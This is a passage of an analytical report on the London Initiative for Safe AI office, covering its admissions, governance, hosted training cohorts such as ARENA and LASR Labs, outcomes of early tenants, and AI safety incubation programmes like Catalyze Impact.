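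### Why an office might be strict

A reference is useful because an office cannot easily test research ability itself. Suppose 100 people apply and 25 of them would do good work. Of those 25, 15 have a strong reference, and so do 15 of the other 75. If the office requires a reference, it admits 30 people, and half of them do good work, compared with a quarter of all applicants. But it also turns away 10 of the 25 good researchers. (All these numbers are invented.)

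Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the number of free desks. If the office has only 30, the rule doubles the number of good researchers it can expect to house, from 7 or 8 to 15. If it has 50 desks and leaves 20 empty, it gains much less by turning Amira away.

An office has reasons to be selective even when it has empty desks. Members may stop asking their neighbours to look for flaws in their ideas if half the people nearby can't find them. Some conversations are also confidential. Apollo was a partner of the British government's AI Safety Institute, and people who test AI systems may learn things about them that developers have not made public. They can speak more freely at lunch if they trust everyone there.

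Because a panel selects the members, admission also brings a new group the recognition it hopes for, but only if the panel judges well and outsiders know that it does.

### When tenants judge newcomers

The people best able to judge a new AI safety group are often its future rivals. If a start-up that planned to test models for deception had applied to LISA in early 2024, Hobbhahn would have been the obvious board member to assess it. But his organization, Apollo, did the same kind of work and might have competed with it for engineers and funding. Rumbelow would have been in a similar position with a new interpretability company.

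The conflict of interest exists even if everyone behaves well. Hobbhahn might have welcomed the newcomer, since he had publicly argued for more AI safety organizations and a group working on the same problem would be a useful neighbour. But a rejected founder would find it hard to believe a competitor's opinion had played no part, and a board member might judge a rival's plan more harshly without noticing. LISA could reduce the problem by having board members give a technical opinion on close competitors and then leave the decision to others.

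Another of the board's roles could have the same effect. LISA met often with board members to make sure existing tenants felt heard and had what they needed. Those tenants might reasonably want quiet rooms and space to grow, and each new organization would leave less of both.

Existing networks probably had a larger effect than rivalry. LISA had grown out of MATS and relied on its mentors and experience to select people. LISA therefore benefited from any skill MATS had at spotting talent, but it was also likely to miss any kind of person MATS tended to overlook, perhaps someone older or someone who worked slowly on an unfashionable problem. This made LISA's judgment less useful as a second opinion.

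### Backing many kinds of research

LISA's founders said they would "guard against groupthink" by encouraging humility and curiosity and by supporting a wide range of research agendas. Nobody knew which agendas would succeed, so LISA wanted to "decorrelate failure", or make it less likely that they would all fail together.

The idea is sound if the agendas are independent. Suppose an office hosts ten, and each has a 20% chance of success. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Now suppose all ten depend on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each agenda has a 40% chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.6¹⁰), or about 50%. Adding more agendas of the same kind would hardly help.

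The research at LISA varied in topic. Its members studied sparse autoencoders, how structure forms inside a network during training, whether different minds arrive at the same basic concepts, and the mathematics of cause and effect. But LISA listed all of these as work its Residents had done through the MATS extension. They were also all technical projects by people who mostly agreed that advanced AI could be very dangerous and that research could make it safer.

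Someone who thinks those dangers are exaggerated, or that technical research mainly helps companies build AI faster, might fail LISA's test of agreement with its mission. An office for AI safety can reasonably turn away people who don't want to work on AI safety, but it then has to hear its most serious critics in some other way, such as by inviting them to speak. Roche and colleagues found that start-ups learned more from nearby firms that were unlike them, so a panel that puts too much weight on cultural fit may also exclude some of the most useful neighbours.

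FAR AI similarly said it wanted FAR Labs to be "welcoming to many viewpoints". Its rules make this a little easier because they admit people who work in advocacy and governance. They also allow four-week visits, so members can hear from someone who disagrees without a long commitment.

LISA's promise later gained some legal backing. Its purposes on the Charity Commission register include "wide-ranging and interdisciplinary" research and a "broad and diverse" contribution to public debate. When it advertised for a chief executive, LISA asked for experience of running a "non-partisan space" that values a wide range of evidence-based views. Trustees can hold the office to this wording, but it would not help Amira get a desk.

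### The trustees and the first chief executive

LISA changed its board as it prepared to become a charity. Fox, Brozowski and Christian Smith resigned as company directors on 25 July 2024, and LISA adopted new articles of association, its basic legal rules, on the same day, according to Endole. Fox and Brozowski continued to run the office as staff. They may have left the board because most charity trustees in England are unpaid. Smith's departure left Ryan Kidd as the only co-director of MATS on the board.

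By September 2025 LISA had five trustees. Charles Ciumei KC, a senior barrister, chaired the board, and the other four were Kidd, Adam Gleave of FAR AI, David Norman and Andrew Sutton. The Charity Commission lists a sixth, Connor Campbell, who joined in March 2026.

Kidd understands what people need when they finish MATS, and Gleave can warn LISA about mistakes FAR AI made with its own office. But MATS is one of LISA's main users, so Kidd has an interest in how much space it gets and what it pays. FAR AI seeks grants from the same large funder as LISA and may want to hire some of LISA's members. As trustees, both must put LISA's interests first, and the other four trustees can outvote them.

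The new structure also gave LISA a reason to look for its first chief executive, probably because the trustees wanted one person to be responsible to them. In early 2025 LISA planned to choose one through two rounds of interviews and a written test, with a deadline at the end of February. The chief executive would also coordinate admissions. LISA's advertisement for the job did not mention the advisory board, so it is unclear whether tenants still had a formal say in who joined.

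It is also unclear whether LISA appointed anyone. Brozowski has since left. The *Mike Brozowski* page of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, lists him as an operations specialist there.

Whoever now handles admissions will soon have many more places to fill. La Vie Zine reported 82,000 square feet at King's Cross. At an illustrative 100 square feet per person, that space would hold about 820 people, nearly seven times as many as the office LISA budgeted for in its Manifund request. A small panel could not read references for so many, so it would probably have to select organizations and programmes and let them choose most of the people, which the December 2025 rules already allow.

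## Training and fellowship cohorts in the London office, 2023 to 2026

Training programmes choose many of the people who work at LISA. In early 2025 LISA listed six that used the office: ARENA, the MATS extension, Pivotal Research, LASR Labs, the PIBBSS Fellowship and Catalyze Impact. Catalyze Impact helps people found organizations, and the others mainly train individual researchers. ARENA's participants stay for up to five weeks, those at LASR Labs for thirteen, and those on the MATS extension for about four months.

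### What each side gains

Like a member organization, a cohort brings in a block of income with little administration. At LISA's August 2025 list prices, thirty people taking a hot desk and all meals for a month and a week would pay a total of about £30,000, though LISA may charge programmes less. Administration stays low only if the programme pays for everyone. LISA invoiced participants in the 2024 MATS extension individually, which made extra work for everyone involved, according to the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*.

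Thirty people who stay for five weeks use only about as much desk time as three who stay for a year, so LISA needs thirty desks to earn the income of three permanent tenants. It then has to find other users for those desks when the course ends. LISA can fill them by hosting several programmes in turn, if their dates fit together.

LISA had reasons besides money to host cohorts. In *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues planned to host established programmes seasonally to improve the quality and variety of thinking among new researchers and organizations. Cohorts also give tenants a regular source of potential hires, and Leap Labs made its first full-time research hire this way.

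LISA gives programmes too short for an ordinary lease, such as a five-week course, a place to work near AI safety researchers, which a hired conference room would not. It provides desks, monitors, credits for meeting rooms and phone booths, and an in-house team that looks after the building. It also offers lunchtime talks, groups that discuss new papers, and access to well-known researchers for workshops and seminars.

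ARENA still has to provide teachers and housing. It has tried scattered Airbnbs, a block of apartments in Dalston and, in summer 2026, a building in Canary Wharf. The Canary Wharf building was 40 minutes from LISA and had no air conditioning during a series of heatwaves. The office was good, but some participants arrived after a bad night's sleep and a long commute.

### ARENA's growth at LISA

ARENA had 11 participants in its third round, in early 2024, and 33 in its fourth that September. In its report on the fourth round, ARENA listed a bigger office among the main changes and said there were about 80 to 100 people at LISA. If that figure included the 33 participants, they made up about a third to two-fifths of the total.

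The course starts with an optional week on neural networks. Participants then spend a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards) and evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. In the final week they do their own project and plan their next job. They write much of their code in pairs, with teaching assistants nearby.

ARENA now aims for about 30 people a round. Applications rose from around 350 for the fourth round to 571 for the eighth, in May and June 2026, or roughly twenty for each place. ARENA wants to expand, and LISA's larger office could give it the room, but it would also need more teaching assistants.

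At the end of each course, ARENA asks participants to rate LISA out of 10. In the fourth round, the question was "How valuable was being in the LISA environment". In its report on the fifth round, ARENA described the question as how valuable it was to be based at LISA, but listed it as how far "being in-person at the LISA offices contributed positively" to the participant's experience. ARENA used both versions again in its report on the seventh round.

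| Round | Dates | Participants | LISA | Perfect scores for LISA | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | September to October 2024 | 33 | 8.9 | – | 8.3 |
| 5.0 | April to May 2025 | 28 | 9.6 | – | 9.3 |
| 6.0 | September to October 2025 | 27 | 9.7 | 23 | 8.7 |
| 7.0 | January to February 2026 | 29 | 9.9 | 26 | 8.9 |
| 8.0 | May to June 2026 | 26 | 9.4 | 21 | 8.7 |

### What a score of 9.9 can show

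These excellent scores show that people who spent five weeks in the office were very glad to be there. Participants rated LISA higher than the teaching in every round, so they were not just giving everything top marks.

The scores don't show how much LISA added, because participants had no second office to compare it with. The wording also combines the benefit of meeting in person with the benefit of meeting at LISA. One participant in the seventh round doubted that they would have succeeded remotely. Someone comparing LISA with remote study could give it a 10 even if a university room with the same classmates and teaching assistants would have worked nearly as well.

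The timing probably raised the scores too, because participants answered on the last day, after weeks with new friends and free meals, and before most of them knew whether the course would lead to a job. ARENA could also tell who had given which answers, since it noted in its report on the sixth round that its youngest and oldest participants, aged 18 and 53, had both rated the course highly. Participants who hoped for a reference or an introduction therefore had some reason to give high scores.

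Scores this close to the maximum are a poor measure of changes from round to round. In the seventh round, 26 of 29 people gave LISA a 10 and the other three gave it a 9, so even a much better office could hardly have scored higher. In the eighth round, 21 of 26 people still gave it a 10, so the drop to 9.4 came from the other five, who must have given it about 7 on average.

During ARENA's fourth round, James Fox was both ARENA's director and LISA's research director, and he reviewed and edited the report that contained LISA's score. He advised ARENA from the fifth round and reviewed that round's report and the next one. Fox now leads the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic science funder. ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall, was also on LISA's advisory board, and ARENA needs LISA's desks for its next course.

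The surveys come from ARENA, a satisfied customer of LISA, and the two organizations had some of the same people in charge. This does not mean that anyone altered the figures. The report Fox edited contains the lowest of the five scores, and ARENA published complaints about the office in 2026.

ARENA could get a better comparison fairly easily because other groups, which it calls satellites, already teach its material. If ARENA and the satellites asked participants the same questions on the last day and again six months later, ARENA could see whether people trained at LISA made more lasting contacts or found work sooner. The participants would differ in other ways, so the result would still be uncertain, but it would be more informative than another score out of 10.

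### Job offers and introductions

Four of the 33 people in ARENA's fourth round had full-time AI safety jobs due to start within four months. A reader commented that it was impressive for four people to get through whole hiring processes during such a short course, and asked whether their employers also worked from LISA and what would have happened without the course. ARENA had not replied by June 2026, although it had answered another reader's question about costs and cited the four jobs as a strong result.

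Some of the four in 2024 may have received their offers before the course began, as people did in later rounds. Eight people had confirmed offers at the end of the fifth round, but ARENA noted that most had held them before they arrived and took the course to prepare for the work. In the eighth round, six people had jobs lined up, and ARENA stated in a footnote that all six had received their offers before the course.

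ARENA has since begun to report how many hiring processes started because of the course. It counted at least two in the sixth round, one in the seventh and two in the eighth, or at least five among 82 participants. The sixth round also led one person to a part-time role. ARENA called the two cases in the eighth round "counterfactual placements", but neither had led to a job offer when the course ended. The count excludes anything that happened later, such as applications to people whom participants had met during the course.

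It is also hard to say how much of this was due to LISA. ARENA's survey does not separate the effects of the course from those of the office, and a teaching assistant could have recommended someone for a job wherever the course took place.

The introductions are easier to link to the building. One participant in the fourth round met people from Apollo and BlueDot and thought they could never have talked to them otherwise. Another discovered that a LASR Labs team was working on something very similar to their own project at another organization, and learned a few things from the team. A participant in the sixth round thought the most valuable part was getting to know people on other programmes, including MATS and LASR Labs.

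When ARENA asked participants in its eighth round for their most valuable gain, 18 of the 26 mentioned technical skills and 12 mentioned personal connections. Many of those connections were probably with classmates, whom they would have met in any office.

Tenants also help the course. Hobbhahn of Apollo gave careers talks in the fifth through eighth rounds and also spoke during the week on evaluations. Participants could ask an employer what he looked for, and he could meet possible applicants in the building where he worked.

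Former participants also return as speakers. Liza Tennant, a reinforcement learning researcher from University College London, took part in the fifth round and gave one of its guest talks. Tennant was working at Google DeepMind by the sixth round, and spoke to the sixth, seventh and eighth cohorts.

The timing of a course could matter a great deal to a small tenant such as Hanna and Joel's group. At the end of the eighth round, 14 of the 26 participants were applying for jobs or already in a hiring process. If Hanna and Joel needed an engineer that month, they could have met most of the 14 over lunch before advertising the job. But so could Apollo, and speakers from Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute had also visited. A two-person group with a few months of money left would have had to offer something those employers didn't, such as more control over the research.

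### LASR Labs and the 90% figure

Unlike ARENA, LASR Labs aims to have participants write and submit a research paper, working in teams of three or four. Participants assess and rank possible projects in the first week, and LASR Labs then forms the teams. Each team spends the remaining twelve weeks on its paper with an experienced supervisor. For the round from January to April 2027, LASR Labs is offering £15,000 for living expenses, plus food, flights and a place in the office.

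Participants have thirteen weeks to get to know the tenants, much longer than in an ARENA course. They also have closer working links. Current and recent supervisors include Felix Hofstätter of Apollo and McDougall, who now works at Google DeepMind, and Apollo has employed former participants. A supervisor who has watched someone run experiments for three months knows far more about that person than an employer can learn in an interview.

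Teams from LASR Labs had three papers at the main NeurIPS conference in 2025, one of which the organizers chose for a talk, and another paper won an award at a workshop that year. These papers show that reviewers outside the office respected the teams' work, but like the papers LISA listed in 2023, they don't show how much the office contributed.

LASR Labs also reports that 90% of people from earlier cohorts have gone on to work in AI safety or security. It lists the AI Security Institute, Apollo, OpenAI and Coefficient Giving among their employers, and says many have continued to work with their supervisors or do safety research as doctoral students. The figure comes from an advertisement for the next round, which does not say how many people were counted, when LASR Labs contacted them or what counted as work. It might include someone who spent six months on a grant and then left the field.

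Even if the figure is exact, selection could explain much of it. LASR Labs looks for people with strong technical skills who want to join a safety team within a year, and many of them might have done so without the programme. If, hypothetically, 70% of equally strong applicants found such work without it, the programme would have changed the outcome for only 20 in every 100 participants.

### The MATS extension and Pivotal

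The 2024 MATS extension is a useful check on ARENA's scores because its participants chose each day where to work. In London, 58% used LISA regularly, 25% came less often, and 17% hardly came at all, even though they had signed up. That is a respectable level of use, but it suggests much less enthusiasm than ARENA's perfect tens. Extension participants had their own projects and few fixed events, so they needed a reason to come in each day, while ARENA's participants had a timetable and a partner expecting them.

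The MATS extension also benefited other people in the office. MATS's London staff started a weekly series of short talks and then passed it to LISA, which opened it to speakers from the rest of the office. People from Apollo and BlueDot spoke at another regular series on Thursdays.

People who shared the office did not always meet. MATS asked people what advice they would give their successors, and one suggested seeking out others at the office even if it meant "awkwardly walking up to them". Some wanted more organized ways to meet people who worked there. MATS also described a group that had set out to extend an earlier participant's research without knowing that person, and an early introduction could have saved the group several weeks.

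About five months after the extension, MATS heard from 18 of its 36 participants, including people who had worked in Berkeley or remotely. Eleven were working full time on AI safety and four were doing some related work, together 83% of respondents. But six of the 18 were independent researchers, and three had no job or funding. MATS could not identify anyone who had planned to join a leading AI company and had clearly done so. A figure like LASR Labs' 90% can therefore include people who still rely on a series of grants.

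Less is publicly recorded about Pivotal, which runs a research fellowship. LISA named it among the programmes in the office, and LASR Labs still did so in 2026, but neither explained what Pivotal's fellows gained from being there.

A cohort can also meet LISA's members without needing desks. LISA invited 30 fellows from two programmes in Cambridge to *Dine & Align*, an evening event, to discuss their work with people from elsewhere in the field. Sixty-one people attended. An evening like this takes a few hours of tenants' time and gives the visitors some of the introductions that ARENA's participants get over five weeks.

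### Noise and turnover

By summer 2026 LISA was so crowded that four of the 26 participants in ARENA's eighth round had trouble concentrating. Participants complained about talks next to the main working area and the lack of space to move between desks, and one found it hard to focus at any time of day. Others liked the bustle, and ARENA attributed the disagreement to personal taste. A new turnstile and an entry app also caused delays.

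That may be true for someone who stays five weeks. Permanent tenants have to work alongside one cohort after another, and ARENA's survey did not include them. A newcomer gains a lot from interrupting an experienced engineer, but the engineer may have already answered the same question for an earlier cohort. If a tenant spends twenty minutes a day helping newcomers, that takes about eight hours over a five-week course. One good hire would easily be worth that time, but a tenant with no vacancies might get little in return.

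Turnover also affects friendships and research. Two people who discover a shared interest in the fourth week of a course have only days to start a project before one of them goes home. Longer programmes give people more time, and ARENA's practice of inviting former participants back also helps. Tenants benefit from turnover too, because it brings in people who have not yet heard all their ideas.

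LISA could reduce the noise at King's Cross by putting courses and permanent tenants on separate floors. But in the hub that Roche and colleagues studied, tenants influenced each other less when they were farther apart, so Apollo might get a quieter office but meet far fewer potential hires. A shared dining room would preserve some contact, since ARENA's participants repeatedly said they learned most about the wider field over lunch and dinner.

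## New organizations and incubation programmes, 2024 to 2026

FAR Labs and LISA have mostly housed existing organizations. FAR AI, AI Impacts and MATS all predate FAR Labs. In London, BlueDot Impact was founded in 2022 and Apollo Research in May 2023, and the founder of Leap Labs sat on LISA's first advisory board. LISA could still have acted as an incubator by helping these three groups through their first years. All three survived that period and have since gone in very different directions.

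### What became of LISA's early tenants

| Organization | Legal form | Size | Main funding | Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Sponsored project, then a for-profit company from 2026 | About 35 in London and 3 in San Francisco, May 2026 | Grants, then investors | Still in LISA's building in March 2026 |
| Leap Labs | Company | 8 | A grant, then venture capital | Old Street, possibly at LISA, and San Francisco |
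| BlueDot Impact | Nonprofit | 4 in 2025, 20 in late 2026 | Grants | Headquarters moved to San Francisco in 2026 |

Apollo left its fiscal sponsor in January 2026 and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) explained that a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its safety tests. The investment firm 50Y led its first funding round. Apollo paid the old nonprofit for its intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer. It reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission first.

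Apollo Research now sells software that monitors AI coding agents, though donors still pay for some of its research and policy work. Its *Expression of Interest (Operations)* gives the London headcount. *Apollo Update May 2026* describes a small San Francisco office and plans for another in Washington. Apollo hoped to expand the San Francisco office to at least ten people by the end of 2026.

Leap Labs stayed small and changed direction. At launch, it promised an engine that would explain what any AI model had learned, and Open Philanthropy granted it $230,000 for that kind of work (*Leap Labs interpretability research*). It later used the same techniques to look for patterns in scientific data, as *The Discovery Engine* describes, and the investor Speedinvest lists it as a supplier of data exploration tools for scientists. Leap still does interpretability research, according to its job listing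 *Senior ML Researcher*, but it may no longer count as an AI safety organization.

BlueDot Impact spent three years with LISA in Moorgate, Whitechapel and Shoreditch, according to the invitation to its *BlueDot Leaving Party*. In 2025 it had four full-time staff in London and $35 million from Open Philanthropy, $25 million of which had arrived that July, according to a BlueDot job notice. By late 2026 its funding from all sources totalled $71 million, according to its *About us* page, and it planned to grow from 20 people to 50 within a year. Most of the staff were leaving for California, though BlueDot still has people in London.

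LISA's contribution to the three organizations' growth is hard to determine. Apollo attracted investors after it had spent years testing models, including for OpenAI and Anthropic, and BlueDot's $25 million came from a funder that had already given it about $10 million. Both could probably have raised that money without LISA's help. The most specific benefit any of the three has reported is still Leap's first research hire. LISA gave all three a good place to work while they grew, but they might well have grown somewhere else.

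### When should a tenant leave?

Apollo Research has stayed at LISA for at least two and a half years. In March 2026 an Apollo job notice still described a building shared with LISA, and *Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!* (Nawab, 2026) told applicants they would work alongside Apollo, BlueDot and ARENA. Start-Up Chile, by contrast, gave each company six months of space.

An incubator has to move tenants out to make room for the next group, while an ordinary shared office has no reason to push out a tenant that pays on time. Thirty-five desks would hold seventeen pairs of founders like Hanna and Joel. A large neighbour can also make hiring harder for a small organization. Apollo's autumn 2025 job notice, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, offered salaries of £100,000 to £200,000, and two founders with $400,000 between them could not compete with the upper half of that range.

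Apollo is much of the reason to be at LISA, and its staff help teach the training cohorts. A strict two-year limit would have forced it out in autumn 2025, in the middle of a hiring round. This would have freed desks for newcomers but removed some of the people they most wanted to meet.

Apollo's notices describe an office in the same building as LISA, which suggests that it has separate rooms and perhaps its own lease. If so, Apollo may not be taking desks from newcomers. That would be a sensible compromise, because Apollo could grow without using LISA's shared space and newcomers could still find its engineers in the building.

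LISA could also charge established companies more. If a company with 35 staff there paid 10% more than the August 2025 rate of £648 a month for each dedicated place, the extra £27,000 a year would pay for three free desks for newcomers. This would be fairer than a time limit, since some groups need longer than others, and it would prevent donors from subsidizing a company that has investors. The move to King's Cross will make the question less urgent for a year or two, until the new floors fill up.

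### How Catalyze Impact forms founding teams

Catalyze Impact set out to create organizations, which LISA did not. Its founders shared Hobbhahn's view that the field needed more employers.

In late 2023, Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program* proposed to bring together up to 20 people for three months, two of them in London, ideally at LISA. Housing and stipends for participants made up nearly half of the $635,000 budget, while office and venue rental came to $41,000, or about 6%. By mid-2024 Catalyze had raised about $130,000 for a reduced version. It ran the first part online in November and December 2024 and the second in London from January 2025.

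Catalyze Impact received over 200 applications. It looked for technical people, generalists who could handle finance, law and hiring, and people with some of both skill sets. It had planned to have a panel of experts with differing views assess whether the most promising research proposals had a clear path to impact and could grow.

During the online phase, participants worked on short projects with several possible co-founders. This let them see how each person handled deadlines and disagreements before they committed to founding an organization together. At the end, each pair decided whether to continue, and Catalyze Impact decided whether to bring them to London. There they worked on their organizations full time and could consult mentors during office hours.

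Catalyze also recruited people to fund the resulting organizations. According to Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Seed Funding Network*, it had a donor circle for people who could give at least $15,000 a year and a separate network for investors with at least $20,000. Donors could choose projects themselves or leave the choice to experts. Catalyze thought $50,000 to $300,000 was enough to launch a nonprofit. Each round would include only three to six proposals.

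### The eleven organizations

Catalyze Impact presented eleven organizations from this first round.

| Organization | Work | Money sought |
|---|---|---|
| Wiser Human | Testing safeguards against AI agents that try to evade them | $400,000 |
| Unnamed company (Jacques Thibodeau) | Tools to automate safety research | $400,000 |
| TamperSec | Tamper-detecting enclosures for AI hardware | Up to $2 million |
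| Netholabs | Brain recordings for whole brain emulation | Investment, no sum given |
| More Light | Protection for whistleblowers at AI companies | About $700,000 |
| Lyra Research | Automated safety research | $100,000 |
| Luthien | Practical systems for controlling untrusted AI | $500,000 |
| Live Theory | New research methods that use adaptive AI | $100,000 to $500,000 |
| Anchor Research | Tests of AI agents that run for days or weeks | $50,000 to $200,000 |
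| Aintelope | Simulations of cooperation based on biology | $475,000 |
| AI Leadership Collective | Fellowships for safety-minded staff at AI companies | $264,000 |

Seven of the eleven named a single founder, which is surprising for a programme built around finding co-founders. Some founders may have met a good partner later, as Luthien's Jai Dhyani seems to have done. Others may have decided after a trial that they would rather work alone.

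Not all of these organizations could do their main work at a desk in LISA's Shoreditch office, since Netholabs records brain activity in mice and TamperSec builds physical devices. Only about four gave London as a base, and More Light split its time between London and San Francisco. Catalyze thanked LISA's staff and published a group photograph taken outside the building, so the whole cohort probably used LISA during the London phase. It is unclear whether any of the eleven kept a desk there afterwards.

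Luthien has the best-documented later history. It raised nearly $190,000 through Catalyze's donor circle within two months of its founding. In early 2026 it joined Seldon Lab, a San Francisco programme that requires a for-profit structure, and announced that it would become a public benefit corporation. At the time, it was still waiting for American tax authorities to approve its charitable status. Luthien cited Apollo's conversion, a few weeks earlier, as a model. An early LISA tenant thus influenced a Catalyze graduate, but the influence need not have depended on a shared office, since Luthien could read about Apollo's plans from Seattle.

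Thibodeau and Ronak Mehta, the founder of Lyra, combined their projects as Coordinal Research. They wrote on Manifund that their team had formed during Catalyze. They failed to win grants in early 2025, but that April an investor whom Mehta had pitched before got back in touch through a coworking connection, and the company raised $125,000. The founders split up in October. Mehta tried again with a new partner, but they parted in January 2026, and Mehta wound the project down after a last push to release an app.

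Coordinal's funding shows how hard it is to assign credit for an investment. Catalyze reported that members of its circle had provided $110,000. If that was part of the $125,000, then Catalyze, Mehta's earlier pitch and a coworking space could each be given some credit for the same investment. The founders split up despite this support.

Cecilia Callas of the AI Leadership Collective moved on to an AI safety communications project, which received seed funding within a few months. Wiser Human wanted $400,000 and had raised $15,000 from the donor circle by mid-2025. Neither Lyra nor Thibodeau's company was still running in late 2026, so at most nine of the original eleven organizations could have been. That maximum counts Callas's new project as a continuation of the AI Leadership Collective. Luthien was active in 2026, but Catalyze does not appear to have published a follow-up on the others,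 so the number could be well below nine.

After the online phase, 66% of participants told Catalyze that the programme had been at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. After the London phase, 85% said so. Working in person may explain some of the increase, but so may selection, because the people who reached London had already found a project worth continuing and passed another selection. Catalyze also reported that the programme had either made an organization possible or sped it up by an average of 11 months, an average based on founders' own guesses. TamperSec had already been working full time since September 2024, two months before the programme began, and had support from three other bodies.

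The founders quoted by Catalyze mostly praised mentors, fellow founders and contacts. Dhyani had not known how to build a company or a nonprofit, and credited the programme with providing structure, information and connections. Francesca Gomez of Wiser Human valued weekly criticism from experts and introductions to people in London. LISA probably made those introductions easier, but none of the quoted founders singled out the office space. This fits the evidence from Start-Up Chile, where money and space alone had no measurable effect.

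By September 2025, Catalyze was planning several programmes a year and preferred to hire staff in the Bay Area, where it hoped to open an office. If later rounds take place there, LISA will lose the programme that came closest to making it an incubator.

### An incubator with desks and one without

Mox describes itself as both a coworking space and an incubator. It offers desks, conference rooms, snacks, a gym and a nap room, and staff of partner organizations can visit free twice a month. Members praise the conversation and the ease of meeting strangers. Mox does not mention founder training, co-founder matching or a cohort that starts together, so in the stricter sense of the terms it is a shared office rather than an incubator.

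The best reason to consider Mox more than that is its connection to a funder. The team behind Mox also runs Manifund, which had moved over $5 million to projects in AI safety and other fields by the time it proposed the office (Manifund, 2025). A new group at Mox can therefore get to know people who make grants. This creates the same awkwardness as at FAR Labs, where the landlord also gives out money.

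Manifund planned to take over 20,000 square feet in San Francisco, enough for 100 to 200 people, because the largest AI companies were there rather than in Berkeley. The previous occupant, Solaris AI, had made a profit renting desks to AI startups, but gave up the lease because it did not think the business could grow large enough for venture investors. An AI coworking space in San Francisco can evidently pay for itself if its tenants are commercial companies. FAR Labs and LISA need grants partly because many of their tenants are themselves grant-funded.

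BlueDot Impact's *Incubator Week* lasts five days and hardly needs an office. Participants study how AI could cause serious harm, test an idea with experts and pitch for up to $200,000, which BlueDot can pay within two weeks. Unlike Catalyze, BlueDot asks most applicants to bring their own co-founder, because it thinks people have usually already met the right person, perhaps as a colleague or friend.

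Coordinal's history partly supports that view. Incubator Week would suit Hanna and Joel, who have already worked together. Amira, who knows nobody in the field, would get more from Catalyze's trial projects.

| | Space | Training | Money | Introductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyze's pilot | About a month in London | Joint projects and mentoring | Stipends on request, then pitches to donors and investors | Co-founders, mentors and funders |
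| Mox | Desks and events all year | No set course | No guaranteed funding, but links to Manifund | Members and visitors |
| Incubator Week | Five days in San Francisco | A short course in founding | Up to $200,000 | Experts and other founders |

BlueDot reports that 50 past participants have raised over $10 million from outside sources, an average of more than $200,000 each. That average is far above what Catalyze has reported for its three featured organizations. But one successful group could account for most of the total, and BlueDot does not say how many organizations there are or how many participants went back to their old jobs. A quick grant may also have made outside donors more willing to give. Readers cannot tell from the total whether the week, the grant or BlueDot's choice of people mattered most.

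### Working out a success rate

A published list of successes may not be enough to show that an incubation programme works. *After launch, how are CE charities progressing* covers 23 charities that Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to start charities, helped launch in four years. One reader found the success rates "implausibly good" and agreed that an outside organization should evaluate them.

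A basic success rate for Catalyze would need a list of everyone who entered the programme, including those who left before London, and the status of every organization two years later. The calculation itself is simple:

success rate = organizations still active after two years ÷ all organizations that entered

Someone would still have to define "active". Coordinal replaced two of the original projects, Callas changed direction, and Leap Labs has done well while moving away from AI safety. Records should therefore include the number of paid staff, the current work and the money raised, with the source of each grant or investment. Otherwise several programmes could count the same success, since an organization can join more than one, as Luthien did with Catalyze and Seldon Lab.

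To estimate what Catalyze added, an evaluator would also need to follow rejected applicants, especially those who nearly got in. Many of them had no organization when they applied, so the evaluator should ask whether they founded one within two years and how it was funded. Pairs that finished the online phase but did not go to London would be a particularly useful comparison, because they had the same chance to find a co-founder but missed the desks, mentoring and most of the introductions to funders.

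One cohort is too small to give a precise success rate. If six of the eleven organizations survived, the rate would be 55%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 28% to 79%. Several programmes could narrow that range by keeping the same records and pooling them. LISA and FAR Labs could add the dates when each group took a desk and left, which would show whether groups with office space did better than similar groups without it. Catalyze's pilot ended in February 2025, so Catalyze could contact its roughly 200 applicants for a two-year check in February 2027.
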